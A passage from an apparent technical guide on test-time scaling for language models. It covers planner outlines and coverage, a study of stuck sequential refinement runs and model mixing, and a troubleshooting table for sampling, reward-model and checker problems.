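The gains are in coverage, so they require a good checker. On AIME, the trained planner raised the smaller model's single-answer accuracy only from 25.4% to 27.5%, so there is little reason to expect majority voting to improve much. Writing more outlines at once didn't reliably help. With the untrained planner, coverage was highest with four outlines for the smaller model and eight for the larger one.

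#### Building on earlier answers

A model can also read its earlier answers and try to improve them. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on olympiad mathematics and reasoning games. One summarises earlier work, another criticises and revises an answer, and a third combines several answers. On average, 53.8% of runs got stuck within four rounds, which means they kept giving similar answers and were unlikely to switch to different ones. Getting stuck does no harm if the answers are right, but otherwise it wastes the remaining budget.

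Choosing randomly among three models at each call made runs less likely to get stuck and raised coverage by 3.3 points over the same number of independent attempts. But simple mixing could lower final accuracy, because a new model might also abandon a correct answer. A version that still mixed models but used the strongest one more often improved accuracy over that model alone by 2.2 points on 400 olympiad questions and 2.3 points on 100 game questions. Those gains are only about nine and two questions, so they need the same paired test as a doubling.

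### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates are nearly identical | The temperature is too low, or requests share a random seed | Check the seeds, then raise the temperature |
| Many candidates are incoherent | The temperature is too high | Lower it, or truncate unlikely tokens |
| Many coherent candidates stop before answering | The length limit is too low | Raise the limit before comparing budgets |
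| Coverage rises but majority-vote accuracy doesn't | The most common answer is wrong on many of the remaining questions | Use a checker or reward model, or vary the prompt or model |
| Coverage rises but best-of-N accuracy levels off or falls | The reward model overrates some wrong candidates | Try weighted best-of-N, a better scorer or a smaller budget |
| Coverage levels off well below 100% | The model almost never solves the remaining questions with this set-up | Try another temperature, planned approaches, longer reasoning or a stronger model |
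| Multiple-choice coverage approaches 100% but accuracy stays low | Lucky guesses inflate coverage | Read the reasoning, or use Cover@τ with a threshold well above chance |
| Programs pass the tests but fail in use | The tests accept wrong programs | Strengthen the tests before drawing more candidates |
| A doubling gains a point, but the interval includes zero | There are too few questions to tell | Add questions, or compare budgets several doublings apart |
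| Early stopping saves computation but loses correct answers | Candidates agree on a wrong answer, or the scores mislead the rule | Require more candidates before stopping, or turn the rule off for that task |
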